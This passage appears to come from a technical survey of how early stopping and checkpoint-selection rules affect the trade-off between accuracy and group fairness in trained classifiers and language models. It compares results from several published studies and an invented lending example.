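For the widest network, stopping on the ordinary loss reduced error from 6.07% to 4.70%, or about 270 fewer mistakes on the 19,962 test images. The limit on the gap was the same in both cases, so early stopping moved the network to a better trade-off curve. The stopped network even made fewer mistakes than the fully trained network without a penalty or adjusted cut-offs, which had an error of 4.99% and a gap of 42.5 points.

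The cut-offs determined the point on the curve. A developer who wanted a gap of 5 points instead of 10 could keep the same checkpoint and adjust the cut-offs again. The comparison covers only the 10-point limit, so the two curves might cross at a stricter one. The limit is also approximate on new data, because the validation set contains only about 180 blond men and failing to recognise one more of them changes the gap by more than half a point.

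At width 5, stopping on the ordinary loss made no difference, as expected for a network that cannot memorise its training data. Judging MinDiff by the gap alone would also be misleading at this width. MinDiff reduced the gap by almost 12 points before the cut-offs were adjusted, but once the cut-offs had brought the gap down to 10 points, the network trained with MinDiff had a slightly higher average error than the one trained without it (6.36% compared with 5.92%). The penalty had moved the small network to a different balance of accuracy and fairness, which adjusting the cut-offs could already achieve.

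The choice of validation loss mattered a lot on CelebA, where stopping on the total loss was worse than not stopping at all for λ = 1.5. This may be because the penalty is lowest at the start of training, when the network treats everyone alike, so the total loss can reach its minimum before the network has learned enough. On Waterbirds, the two versions performed about equally well.

Flooding and early stopping performed almost equally well at width 64 with λ = 1.5, but flooding depended less on the penalty weight. With λ = 0.5, flooding gave an error of 4.80%, compared with 5.45% for early stopping. On Waterbirds, by contrast, flooding helped only a little, while early stopping and weight decay both improved the large models substantially. Veldanda and colleagues also tried smaller batches, which add noise to each step, but these helped only models that were just about large enough to fit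 the training data. They conclude that no single technique works best for every data set and model size.

### Whether the penalty is needed at all

None of these tables includes a network trained without the penalty and stopped early. This omission matters because early stopping could help the cut-offs even if MinDiff did nothing, by preserving the borderline scores that memorising removes. Without the penalty, full training followed by cut-off adjustment gave an error of 5.76% at width 64, already better than the 6.07% with MinDiff.

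The results for different penalty weights give some indirect evidence that the penalty contributed. Among the stopped networks of width 64, error fell from 5.45% with λ = 0.5 to 4.79% with λ = 1 and 4.70% with λ = 1.5. The first fall is larger than the run-to-run uncertainty. If only early stopping had mattered, λ would have made no difference to these networks. Among the fully trained networks, error did not fall as λ rose. MinDiff therefore seems to have started working again when training stopped earlier, though a stopped network without the penalty would have been a more direct test.

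Sagawa and colleagues did include such a comparison, with a different fair learner. Their method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. It gives each group a weight, raises the weights of high-loss groups at every step, and updates the network using those weights. Like MinDiff, it has little effect once the network has memorised its labels, because every group's training loss is then close to zero.

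They fine-tuned large pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. Each group combined a label with a misleading feature, such as the background of a bird photograph or a negative word in a sentence. The short runs lasted a small, fixed number of epochs. The table shows test accuracy for the worst-off group.

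| Data set | Ordinary, full | Ordinary, short | Group DRO, full | Group DRO, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 6.7% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 25.0% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.0% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Without a fairness objective, early stopping greatly reduced accuracy on the worst-off group in both image data sets, but with group DRO it raised that group's accuracy in all three data sets. When a network cannot fit every training case, its objective determines which cases it misclassifies. When training stopped, the ordinary Waterbirds network had an accuracy of only 7.1% on the worst-off group's training images, while the network trained with group DRO had 74.2%.

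The fixed schedule may have been especially bad for ordinary training, so a wider search by Sagawa and colleagues is a useful check. They chose the epoch and weight-decay strength that gave the highest validation accuracy for the worst-off group. Ordinary training then reached 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, only a few points more than full training, while group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%. Choosing the stopping time well could not replace a fair learner in these experiments.

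This only partly fills the gap in the MinDiff study, because Sagawa and colleagues used the same cut-offs for every group. An early checkpoint that classifies blond men poorly might still rank them well, and a lower cut-off would then identify many of the men it had missed.

The short group DRO runs also had lower overall accuracy. On CelebA, average accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 94.7% after full training with the same method, while accuracy for the worst-off group rose by 47 points. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell by about 4 points and the worst-off group gained 9. Many developers would accept the trade-off on CelebA, but it is less clear that they would accept the one on Waterbirds.

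These gains did not require early stopping. With strong weight decay instead, group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy for the worst-off group on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, while ordinary training reached 21.3% and 37.8%. Sagawa and colleagues used this setting to show that accuracy drops more between training and test data for smaller groups. On Waterbirds, it dropped 15.4 points for the smallest group, which had 56 training images, and 1.0 point for the largest.

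To compensate, they added C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant they tuned. If one group is a hundredth the size of another, its addition is ten times as large, so group DRO keeps lowering its training loss even after that loss looks acceptable. This raised accuracy for the worst-off group on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. The adjustment also helped with early stopping, but they warned that early stopping is difficult to study rigorously because the groups' losses have not settled when training ends.

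### Other penalties and data sets

In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found similar failures with several penalties on two other tasks. The first was detecting five conditions in chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public data set. They measured disparity as the difference in AUC between men and women. On the training data, the average difference was at most 0.004, with or without a penalty.

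On the test data, the difference was 0.047 without a penalty, 0.087 with a penalty for equalized odds and 0.076 with one for demographic parity. This is weak evidence that the penalties made the network less fair, because the test set had only 234 images, few of which would show any given condition. On about 45,000 validation images, the differences ranged from 0.005 to 0.011, with 0.007 for the network without a penalty. The penalties did not help much on either set.

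A penalty on the difference between the groups' losses seemed to work better, reducing the average test difference to 0.028. For consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung), the difference between men and women fell from 0.088 to 0.016. The differences between age groups grew, but a developer who chose a checkpoint by the difference between men and women would not have noticed.

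Cherepanova and colleagues also applied the penalty to held-out cases, but the average test differences were between 0.054 and 0.091, no better than without a penalty. Memorised training labels were therefore probably not the whole problem. The researchers suggest that the network overfitted the penalty to the held-out cases. Using a validation set to choose among a few dozen checkpoints carries a much smaller risk of such overfitting, because the network's parameters never adapt to the validation cases.

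Their second task, face recognition, shows how a validation set can still fail. The standard network was less accurate for women, so they trained a network to separate women's faces from one another by a wider margin. On new photographs of people in the training data, the accuracy gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points. On photographs of other people, it rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points. A stopping rule based on the first set of photographs would have favoured a network that was less fair to people outside the training data.

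One way to reduce overfitting without shortening training is to limit how much of the network the penalty can change. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) does this by applying fairness constraints while adjusting only the last layer of a trained network.

*Equal Improvability* (2022) reported no overfitting in a network with five layers of 200 neurons, trained on records of 1,000 German borrowers. The paper measured fairness by whether rejected applicants in each group would have the same chance of acceptance after a limited improvement, such as moving from an unskilled to a skilled job. This measure depends on the network's decisions and not on the true labels, so memorising the labels would not remove a gap between the groups. With the fairness penalties, the network's training error was about 13%, so it had not memorised the labels.

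The disparity also grew from training to test data, from 1.8 points to 4.9 with one penalty and from 1.5 to 4.7 with another. The test set had only about 200 people, so sampling error could explain much of the increase. The experiment therefore does not contradict the results on MinDiff, and it may not even rule out overfitting in its own setting.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No later study seems to have directly repeated the 2022 MinDiff stopping experiment, so its exact result still rests on two image data sets. More recent experiments support parts of the explanation.

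In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared disparity on training and test data for ordinary networks and several fair learners on COMPAS and Adult. On COMPAS, every method had higher disparity on the test data than on the training data, especially when there were few training cases. Some penalties, including some for demographic parity, made this gap up to twice as large as under ordinary training. This confirms that a penalty can stay active throughout training and still leave disparity on new data.

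They also proved upper bounds on the expected difference. The bound for demographic parity is lower when the model retains less information about the individual people in its training data, and when the groups are closer in size. It contains the term

1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in the two groups. With 500 people in each group, this is 0.0040. With 900 in one and 100 in the other, it is 0.0109, almost three times as large.

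This led Laakom and colleagues to draw half of every training batch from each group. On COMPAS with 2,500 training cases, the gap between men's and women's average scores on test data fell from 2.6 to 0.3 points with a penalty on that gap, and from 9.8 to 0.8 points with HSIC, a penalty on the statistical dependence between score and group. They report no error rates for this comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from sacrificing accuracy. The theory also suggests that early stopping might help, because a network trained for less time usually retains less about individual cases, but they did not test this.

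On CelebA, *FairDropout* (2025) provides more direct evidence that memorising harms the worst-off group. It trains a network in which some neurons are meant to store details specific to individual examples, then switches those neurons off. Accuracy for the worst-off group levelled off at about 45% with those neurons on, close to the result of ordinary training, and at around 80% with them off. Developers may therefore be able to get some of the benefit of early stopping without cutting training short.

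Researchers still use both MinDiff and early stopping but seldom test them together. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) used MinDiff as a baseline in a network with a single hidden layer, varying λ over 17 values but training every model for five epochs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) chose its stopping criteria by validation accuracy for the worst-off group, as Sagawa and colleagues did in their wider search.

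*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested group DRO on much smaller training sets, most of them with 800 images. Group DRO improved average accuracy across groups on most data sets, usually by more than a method that used a small, balanced subset of the data. But it took longer to converge than ordinary training, which usually finished well before 300 epochs. A developer who took the stopping epoch from an ordinary run could therefore stop group DRO before it converged.

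## Comparisons of rules for choosing when to stop

Early stopping requires choosing a metric to monitor. On CelebA, stopping based on the ordinary validation loss improved the largest network, but using the total loss, which includes the penalty, gave a worse result than full training. Other rules use disparity directly or the error of the worst-off group. Two reasonable rules can select very different models from the same training run.

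### Five rules applied to one run

In this invented example, a lender trains a fair learner for 50 epochs and evaluates it on validation data every ten epochs. The groups are the same size, and disparity is the gap in approval rates.

| Epoch | Validation loss | Error | Disparity | Error in the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 24% | 4 points | 28% |
| 20 | 0.46 | 18% | 18 points | 21% |
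| 30 | 0.50 | 23% | 9 points | 25% |
| 40 | 0.47 | 15% | 20 points | 19% |
| 50 | 0.44 | 14% | 26 points | 15% |

No checkpoint dominates another on error and disparity, and each of these five rules keeps a different one:

| Rule | Procedure | Epoch kept |
|---|---|---|
| Patience on validation loss | End training after two measurements in a row without a new lowest loss, and keep the lowest so far | 20 |
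| Weighted sum | Keep the lowest value of error + 0.5 × disparity | 40 |
| Disparity budget | Keep the lowest loss among checkpoints with a disparity of 10 points or less | 30 |
| Distance to the optimal point (DTO) | Keep the lowest value of √(error² + disparity²) | 10 |
| Worst-off group | Keep the lowest error in the group with the higher error | 50 |

A patience rule based on the loss doesn't require data on group membership. It works well only if a low loss comes with an acceptable disparity and no later checkpoint would have been better. Here training stopped at epoch 40, so the lender never reached epoch 50, where the loss would have been lowest.

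The weighted sum requires the lender to decide how much extra error to accept for a given reduction in disparity. With a weight of 0.5, the lender will accept one more point of error to remove two points of disparity. With a weight of 1, the rule would keep epoch 10 instead of epoch 40. A budget sets a limit on disparity instead, which may suit a lender who has to meet a fixed standard. But a budget doesn't favor a disparity of 4 points over one of 9 when both are within the limit, and it needs a fallback in case no checkpoint meets the limit.

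DTO implicitly weights disparity against error through the units used to measure them. In this run, error varies by 10 points and disparity by 22. If the lender rescales both to run from 0 to 1 and measures distance from the best value of each, DTO keeps epoch 40 instead of epoch 10. The worst-off group rule does not use approval rates, and in this run it keeps the checkpoint with the largest disparity.

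### Ranking checkpoints and ending training

A rule that ranks finished checkpoints well may be bad at deciding when to end a run. The weighted sum in the example is 26 at epoch 10, 27 at epoch 20 and 27.5 at epoch 30. With a patience of two measurements, training would end at epoch 30 and the lender would keep the checkpoint from epoch 10, although epoch 40 has the lowest sum.

Apicella and colleagues measured how much this matters for ordinary classifiers. They trained small networks on 26 tabular data sets for up to 20,000 epochs and recorded test performance after every epoch. They applied each rule in two ways, once to the full run and once with training stopped after 20 epochs without improvement. They calculated how far the kept checkpoint's test score fell below the best in the run, as a share of that best score. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the table gives the 95th percentile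 of this shortfall, which one run in twenty exceeded. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the classes.

| Measure of performance | Number watched on validation data | Full run | Patience of 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Cross-entropy | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 10.4% | 19.8% |
| Macro-F1 | Cross-entropy | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 | 17.1% | 43.4% |

Watching the measure of interest worked better than watching cross-entropy when the whole run was available, but worse when the watched measure was also used to decide when to end training. A likely reason is that accuracy and macro-F1 depend on counts of correct and incorrect classifications, so they can stay flat or fluctuate for 20 epochs while the loss is still slowly falling. A patience of 20 is also very short for a run of 20,000 epochs. The researchers also trained a much deeper network, ResNet-50,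 with cross-entropy on two image data sets. When they watched macro-F1, its shortfall was 2.1% with either version.

The experiments included no fairness measures. Disparity is likely to be an even worse signal for when to stop training, because it is also computed by counting decisions, often for fewer people, and it can be close to zero before the network has learned anything. A patience rule based only on disparity might stop training almost immediately.

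One remedy, which Apicella and colleagues propose for further research, is to use one measure to decide when to stop training and another to select the model. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) had already done this. It ended training after five epochs without improvement on validation data, then selected models by DTO. The software it used, *fairlib* (2022), can automatically pick the best epoch of a run by DTO.

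In the FFB benchmark, Han and colleagues noted that the fairness of many methods is unstable during training, and recommended stopping once the learning rate is low enough. This rule doesn't require monitoring a noisy signal. By the time training stops, each step changes the model only slightly, so the exact epoch should matter less. They split their data into training and test sets only, which left no validation set for comparing checkpoints. Under this rule, the penalty weight determines the trade-off, and the stopping time serves only to let the model settle.

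### Adding disparity to the stopping condition

Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, tested a weighted sum as a stopping condition. A graph neural network classifies a person using the records of people linked to them as well as their own. Sasaki compared eight training methods, four network designs and three stopping conditions on nine graphs, although some combinations could not run. Two of the conditions maximised accuracy or F1 on its own. The third, called Mixed, maximised

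accuracy + F1 − 0.5 × (demographic parity gap + equal opportunity gap)

Sasaki illustrates the benefit of Mixed with the Credit data, which cover 30,000 people. With FairDrop, a method that removes links likely to cause biased predictions, the equal opportunity gap was already below one percentage point when training stopped on accuracy, at 0.70, and fell to 0.21 under Mixed. Accuracy fell from 77.99% to 77.71%.

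This is weak evidence for the stopping condition. The network design also changed between the two results, so either change could have reduced the gap. More importantly, 77.9% of the people in the data have a positive label, so a classifier that labeled everyone positive would have about the same accuracy as FairDrop and no gap.

The results on YAGO, a graph of people taken from a public knowledge base, are more informative. The groups are people of Western and non-Western nationality, and the task is to distinguish politicians, officials and academics from artists and entertainers. A classifier that always chose the more common label would be right about 52% of the time.

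| Method on YAGO | Accuracy, stopped on accuracy | Accuracy, Mixed | Equal opportunity gap, stopped on accuracy | Equal opportunity gap, Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9% | 58.9% | 33.3 points | 8.8 points |
| FairDrop | 61.6% | 58.4% | 17.2 points | 2.0 points |
| NIFTY | 71.3% | 70.4% | 32.0 points | 23.1 points |

NIFTY, a fair learner that penalises sensitivity to small changes in the data, reduced disparity by 9 points and accuracy by less than 1 point. Ordinary training reduced disparity far more, but its accuracy fell most of the way to the level of guessing. The network design also changed in this comparison.

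To separate the influences, Sasaki calculated how much of the variation in each measure came from the method, the network design and the stopping condition, using Shapley values, which divide a total among several contributing factors. These are the shares due to the stopping condition:

| Type of graph | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables with links added between similar records | 2.4% | 38.4% | 48.5% |
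| Social networks | 7.4% | 14.7% | 29.7% |
| Knowledge graphs | 44.2% | 47.4% | 49.5% |

On the knowledge graphs, the stopping condition strongly affected both accuracy and disparity, and the more accurate models usually had larger disparities. This suggests that changing the condition mostly moved models along a trade-off curve. On the tables with added links, the condition affected disparity but hardly affected accuracy. This is weak evidence that fairness can improve without a trade-off, because accuracy on Credit, one of the two data sets in that category, barely changes even when a classifier stops distinguishing between people.

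### Excluding classifiers that treat everyone alike

AdaFair (Iosifidis and Ntoutsi, 2019), a boosting method, has two safeguards against this problem. Boosting builds a classifier by adding many simple ones, each trained with extra weight on the cases that earlier ones got wrong. The number of simple classifiers corresponds to the number of epochs. AdaFair also gives extra weight to misclassified people in whichever group the combined classifier currently treats worse.

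They use balanced error, the average of the error rates for people with positive and negative labels. A classifier that gave everyone in Credit a positive label would have an ordinary error of 22% but a balanced error of 50%. AdaFair ends training in any of three cases:

- The error of the newest simple classifier reaches 50%.
- The equalized odds gap falls within a small tolerance, and the balanced error is not 50%.
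- Training reaches the maximum number of rounds.

The exception for a balanced error of 50% prevents the algorithm from stopping just because it treats everyone alike. After training, AdaFair keeps the number of simple classifiers that minimises

c × balanced error + (1 − c) × error + equalized odds gap

where c is between 0 and 1, and the gap is the sum of the differences in false positive and false negative rates. A developer can recover any earlier stage by dropping the classifiers added later, so there is no need to save separate checkpoints. A follow-up, *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (2022), still made this choice after training and left choosing the number of rounds during training to future work.

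### How the rule decides which method wins

Researchers who compare fair learners must also choose a selection rule, and their conclusions can depend on it. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, found that earlier studies had selected models by lowest loss, by highest accuracy, by eye from a plotted curve, by the best fairness within an accuracy limit, by the best accuracy within a fairness limit, and by DTO.

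The researchers applied seven rules to four methods for predicting which of 28 professions a person has from an online biography. The people fell into four groups, defined by sex and by whether they came from a wealthy country. The rules chose models on validation data, and the researchers scored those models by DTO on test data. Each of the four methods came first under at least one rule. INLP, which repeatedly removes information about the group from the text's numerical representation, came first when the rule chose each method's most accurate model, but last under DTO.

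The rule also changed what a single method seemed to achieve. These are test results for A-ADV, an adversarial method, with the gap in true positive rates combined across professions:

| Rule for choosing the model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 81.3% | 41.4 points |
| Smallest gap, losing at most 10 points of accuracy | 74.9% | 34.6 points |
| Smallest DTO | 69.7% | 21.2 points |
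| Smallest gap | 37.9% | 1.0 point |

The candidates included models with different penalty settings, so the table does not isolate the effect of stopping time. But the paper opens by comparing models from the fifth and ninth epochs of one ordinary training run, which differ only in stopping time. For paralegals, the fifth-epoch model was more equal but recognised fewer people in every group. For DJs, the ninth-epoch model was reasonably equal between wealthy and other countries but not between the sexes, while the fifth-epoch model was unequal in both respects and seemed to recognise more DJs overall. Judging which checkpoint is fairer requires deciding how to combine these gaps.

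If one model dominates another, it also has a smaller DTO, so the model with the smallest DTO is always on the measured trade-off curve. Its position on the curve depends on the scales and the ideal point. For example, moving the ideal point from the best accuracy achieved to 100% favours more accurate models. Han, Baldwin and Cohn therefore suggest comparing methods by the area under the whole curve, which doesn't require selecting a model. This helps a researcher rank methods, but a lender still has to choose one model to deploy.

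### A disparity budget on Adult

Rivas and Frank used the budget rule for their classifiers on the Adult census data. The budget, written τ, limits the squared difference between men's and women's average scores. With τ = 0.015, for example, the averages may differ by √0.015, or 12.2 points. Each epoch has four steps:

1. The algorithm updates the classifier on deliberately altered inputs, using the ordinary loss plus penalties for exceeding the budget.
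2. It measures the loss and the score difference on the validation set, also with altered inputs.
3. If the score difference is within the budget and the loss is the lowest so far among such epochs, it saves the checkpoint. Until then, it keeps the checkpoint that exceeds the budget least as a fallback.
4. It adjusts the penalties. One multiplier rises or falls with the excess over the budget, and a second doubles if the excess is not shrinking quickly enough.

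The 30 runs covered two types of classifier, five budgets and three random seeds, and none needed the fallback. Avoiding the fallback is fairly easy, because a barely trained network may meet the budget by giving everyone similar scores. Choosing the qualifying checkpoint with the lowest loss helps avoid keeping such a model. Training ran for the full 40 epochs in 27 runs, so the rule mostly chose among saved checkpoints rather than shortening training.

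These are the small neural network's average results on unaltered test inputs. A positive equal opportunity gap means the classifier correctly identified a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, and a negative one means the reverse.

| Budget τ | Allowed score difference | Balanced accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.5% | 18.3 points | +8.7 points |
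| 0.025 | 15.8 points | 76.4% | 15.0 points | +2.1 points |
| 0.020 | 14.1 points | 75.5% | 12.8 points | −2.8 points |
| 0.015 | 12.2 points | 74.3% | 10.0 points | −8.7 points |
| 0.010 | 10.0 points | 73.0% | 7.9 points | −13.5 points |
| 0.005 | 7.1 points | 69.9% | 4.1 points | −21.6 points |

The parity gap fell steadily as the budget tightened, although the budget limits scores and guarantees nothing about decisions. The last step caused the largest loss of balanced accuracy, 3.0 points, while reducing disparity by 3.8 points. The step before it lowered balanced accuracy by 1.4 points and disparity by 2.2. Logistic regression lost more balanced accuracy, falling from 72.7% to 61.1% between the loosest and tightest budgets.

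The table compares separate runs for each budget and does not follow one model through training. Rivas and Frank also say that the rule still needs to be compared with a fixed penalty weight. Their results therefore show that the rule can achieve a chosen level of disparity, but not that it produces a better trade-off curve than a simpler method.

### Why the equal opportunity gap reversed

The equal opportunity gap shrank at first, then grew in women's favour until it was more than twice its original size. Rivas and Frank derive an identity that helps to explain the reversal:

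parity gap = p_m × (equal opportunity gap) + (1 − p_m) × (false positive gap) + (p_m − p_w) × (women's true positive rate − women's false positive rate)

Here p_m and p_w are the shares of men and women who are high earners, about 31% and 11% in Adult. Each gap is the men's rate minus the women's. For the network with τ = 0.015, the three terms are roughly −2.7, +1.5 and +11.3 points, which add up to the measured parity gap of about 10 points.

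The last term exists because a larger share of men than women in the data are high earners. It shrinks only if the classifier gets worse at telling high-earning women from other women. Otherwise, the parity gap can fall below about 11 points only if at least one of the other terms becomes negative. This means the classifier either recognises a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, or wrongly gives a positive prediction to a larger share of the remaining women than of the remaining men. The conflict comes from the base rates, so choosing a different epoch cannot remove it.

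Rivas and Frank also prove that the equal opportunity gap changes sign exactly when women's true positive rate gains on men's by more than the original gap. With τ = 0.015, men's true positive rate fell from 63.5% to 52.3% and women's rose from 54.7% to 61.0%, a relative gain for women of 17.4 points, twice the original gap of 8.7. Most of the improvement in parity came from fewer positive decisions for men, whose rate of positive decisions fell by 6.4 points, while women's rose by only 1.8. Rivas and Frank call this levelling down, and a lender who recorded only the gap between the groups would miss it too.

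A second limit, on the equal opportunity gap, would prevent the lender from unknowingly accepting a large reversal. If that limit were 5 points in either direction, only τ = 0.025 and τ = 0.020 would qualify on average, and the lowest available parity gap would be 12.8 points. The lender would have to check the actual checkpoint against this limit, because the equal opportunity gap varied so much between runs. The gap also changed sign at a different budget for logistic regression, where it averaged +3.6 points at τ = 0.020 and −3.0 at τ = 0.015.

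## Checkpoint studies of models trained without a fairness objective

Many developers train for accuracy alone. If they save checkpoints, their only control over disparity is choosing which one to use. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect this to reduce disparity much. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, short runs of ordinary training left the worst-off group much worse off on two of three data sets. The most striking result in favour of early stopping comes from a language model.

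### "Male" and "female" in Pythia

In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They adapted sentences from WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes about jobs. Each sentence contains a stereotypically male occupation, a stereotypically female one, and a pronoun that clearly refers to one of them, as in "The mechanic called the secretary and wished her luck." They turned each sentence into two questions. Here, one asks for the gender of the secretary, which is female, and the other asks for the gender of the mechanic, which the sentence doesn't give. The model can answer "male", "female" or "not specified".

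They used two measures. Average rank is the position of the correct answer when all the words in the model's vocabulary are sorted by probability, so lower is better. The second is a divergence computed separately for each answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p among the three options, and m = (1 + p)/2, the divergence is

½ × [log(1/m) + p × log(p/m)]

averaged over the questions. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 when p = 1, 0.06 when p = 0.5, 0.31 when p = 0.1 and 0.5 when p = 0. The disparity is the difference between the divergence on questions where "male" is correct and on those where "female" is.

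In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the two answers separated after about 80,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The rank of "male" improved, and the model became more confident about it than about "female". Stopping at 80,000 steps would have reduced the divergence gap by 92.5%, from 0.73 to 0.05. It would also have lowered accuracy by 1.7% on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage.

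The printed formula cannot produce a gap above 0.5, so the 0.73 must be on a different scale. If the scales differ only by a constant factor, the percentage reduction still holds.

### What the small gap is worth

The 1.7% and the 92.5% come from different tasks, and LAMBADA accuracy does not measure how well the model answers questions about gender. After step 80,000, the model improved on those questions when the right answer was "male". Stopping at that step gives up this improvement and does not obviously help anyone for whom the right answer is "female". At least part of the gain in fairness is therefore levelling down, as in the experiments of Rivas and Frank.

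A small gap can also mean that the model is equally bad at both answers. If it gives each correct answer a probability of 10%, the divergence gap is zero. If it gives "male" 90% and "female" 50%, it is better at both, but the gap is 0.06. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an example from models that predict students' performance. In one model, adversarial training brought the difference between the groups' ROC curves (which plot true positives against false positives) close to zero, but AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.711, and the reduction in the difference was not statistically significant. Patel and colleagues criticise earlier work for calling poorly performing models fair, so they also report average rank. But they measure their main trade-off with the divergence gap and LAMBADA.

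It is also unclear how much the gap reflects stereotypes. Two of the study's three main charts use only sentences in which the pronoun fits the stereotype. On the questions in that set with a gendered answer, a model that guessed from the occupation alone would always be right and have no gap. An older measure, which counts how often the model picks the stereotypical answer, showed no detectable change around step 80,000. Patel and colleagues conclude that this measure is too coarse because it doesn't account for the model's confidence. They may be right, but a developer who relied on it would have had no reason to stop training at that point.

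The researchers repeated each evaluation five times, changing only the order of the three options, and found a significant difference between "male" and "female" after about 80,000 steps (p < 0.01). This makes it unlikely that the order of the options caused the split, but it doesn't show whether a second training run would split at the same step, or at all. They also used the same questions to choose the stopping point and to measure its benefit. In the smallest model they studied, with 160 million parameters, the average rank of "female" pointed to a checkpoint near step 100,000 instead.

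The study did not compare early stopping with simpler corrections to the finished model. Lowering the score of "male" by a fixed amount, a form of threshold adjustment, might close much of the gap without reducing performance on LAMBADA. Without that comparison, the study can't show whether early stopping reaches a better trade-off curve.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one data set and one family of research models, with gender as a binary attribute and stereotypes drawn from US labour statistics. A checkpoint that looks better for gender could be worse for another attribute. They also write that early stopping "simply works around bias, instead of truly mitigating it".

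### Why private training slows some groups

Early stopping has also been proposed as the main fairness control for models trained with differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A lower ε is stricter, since the factor is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and 148 for ε = 5.

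The standard method, DP-SGD, changes each step of gradient descent. It computes a separate gradient for every person in the batch and clips (shortens) any gradient longer than a limit C. It then adds random noise, scaled in proportion to C, to the sum of the clipped gradients. Each step uses some of the privacy budget, so stopping earlier gives a stronger privacy guarantee, regardless of its effect on disparity.

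Suppose a batch has 90 borrowers from group A, whose gradients have length 1, and 10 from group B, whose gradients have length 5 because the model fits them badly. If the gradients within each group all point the same way, their sum has length 90 for A and 50 for B. Clipping at C = 1 leaves A's sum at 90 but cuts B's to 10. The noise is equally large in both directions, so it can mask B's sum much more easily than A's.

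Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, showed the effect with a training set of handwritten digits that contained few eights. Differentially private training lowered accuracy by 7 points on the other digits and 68 points on the eights. Training for more epochs used up the privacy budget without closing the gap. They proposed adapting the gradient clipping to each group.

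Group size only partly explains why some groups lose more accuracy than others. Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2022) report in *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* that later work found that groups with large gradients, or with many members close to the decision boundary, also lose more accuracy. They add that separate clipping limits leak extra information, so the algorithm needs more noise to compensate.

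The noise added in private training gives developers a reason to stop early even if they don't care about fairness between groups. In a simulation in *How Private is Your Attention?* (2025), test error fell until about iteration 140 and then rose as noise accumulated.

### Two stopping criteria for private training

*Balancing Learning Model Privacy, Fairness, and Accuracy With Early Stopping Criteria* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023; first online in 2021) proposed using the instability that clipping and noise cause. Disparity kept swinging from epoch to epoch even after accuracy had levelled off, so a developer could wait for accuracy to settle and then stop at an epoch when disparity was low. The full results are in a chapter of the same name in Tao Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Privacy-Preserving and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022).

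The first criterion compares each epoch with the worst values on the validation set since accuracy settled. Training stops when

α × (highest disparity/current disparity − 1) + (current accuracy/lowest accuracy − 1)

reaches a chosen threshold. The second criterion ignores accuracy and stops training once disparity has fallen for three epochs in a row.

In the experiments α was 0.001, so halving the disparity counted at most as much as raising accuracy by 0.1%. With thresholds of 0.02 or more, disparity alone could trigger the first criterion only if it fell below a twentieth of its highest value. In practice this criterion mostly responded to accuracy.

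Chance alone can trigger the second criterion. If disparity varied randomly with no trend, any four successive values would be in falling order one time in 24, or about once in the 30 epochs after training settled. The rule can still be useful because the random noise has changed the model itself. A low disparity caused by that noise should therefore carry over to new people, unlike one caused by the particular people in the validation set. The thesis chapter shows disparity moving in similar ways on validation and test data, though sometimes at different levels.

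The researchers tested the criteria on recognising sex from face photographs, with race as the group, and on judging whether film reviews were positive, with the writer's dialect as the group. They averaged the test results over three noise levels and measured disparity as the demographic parity gap.

| Stopping rule | Faces: accuracy | Faces: disparity | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
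| First criterion | 77.5% | 9.7 points | 78.2% | 7.7 points |
| Second criterion | 76.7% | 9.2 points | 78.1% | 8.7 points |
| Best validation accuracy | 77.9% | 14.0 points | 78.2% | 10.5 points |
| Always epoch 100 | 77.8% | 12.6 points | 78.3% | 10.0 points |

On average, the first criterion reduced disparity by 2 to 4 points and accuracy by less than half a point. In some cases the stopped model was better on both measures. For example, with the middle noise level on faces, it had an accuracy of 78.2% and a gap of 10.6 points, which was better than both baselines. But when the researchers used the equal opportunity gap at the lowest noise level, the criterion reduced a gap of 2.4 points by 0.2 and lost almost 4 points of accuracy compared with the epoch that had the highest validation accuracy.

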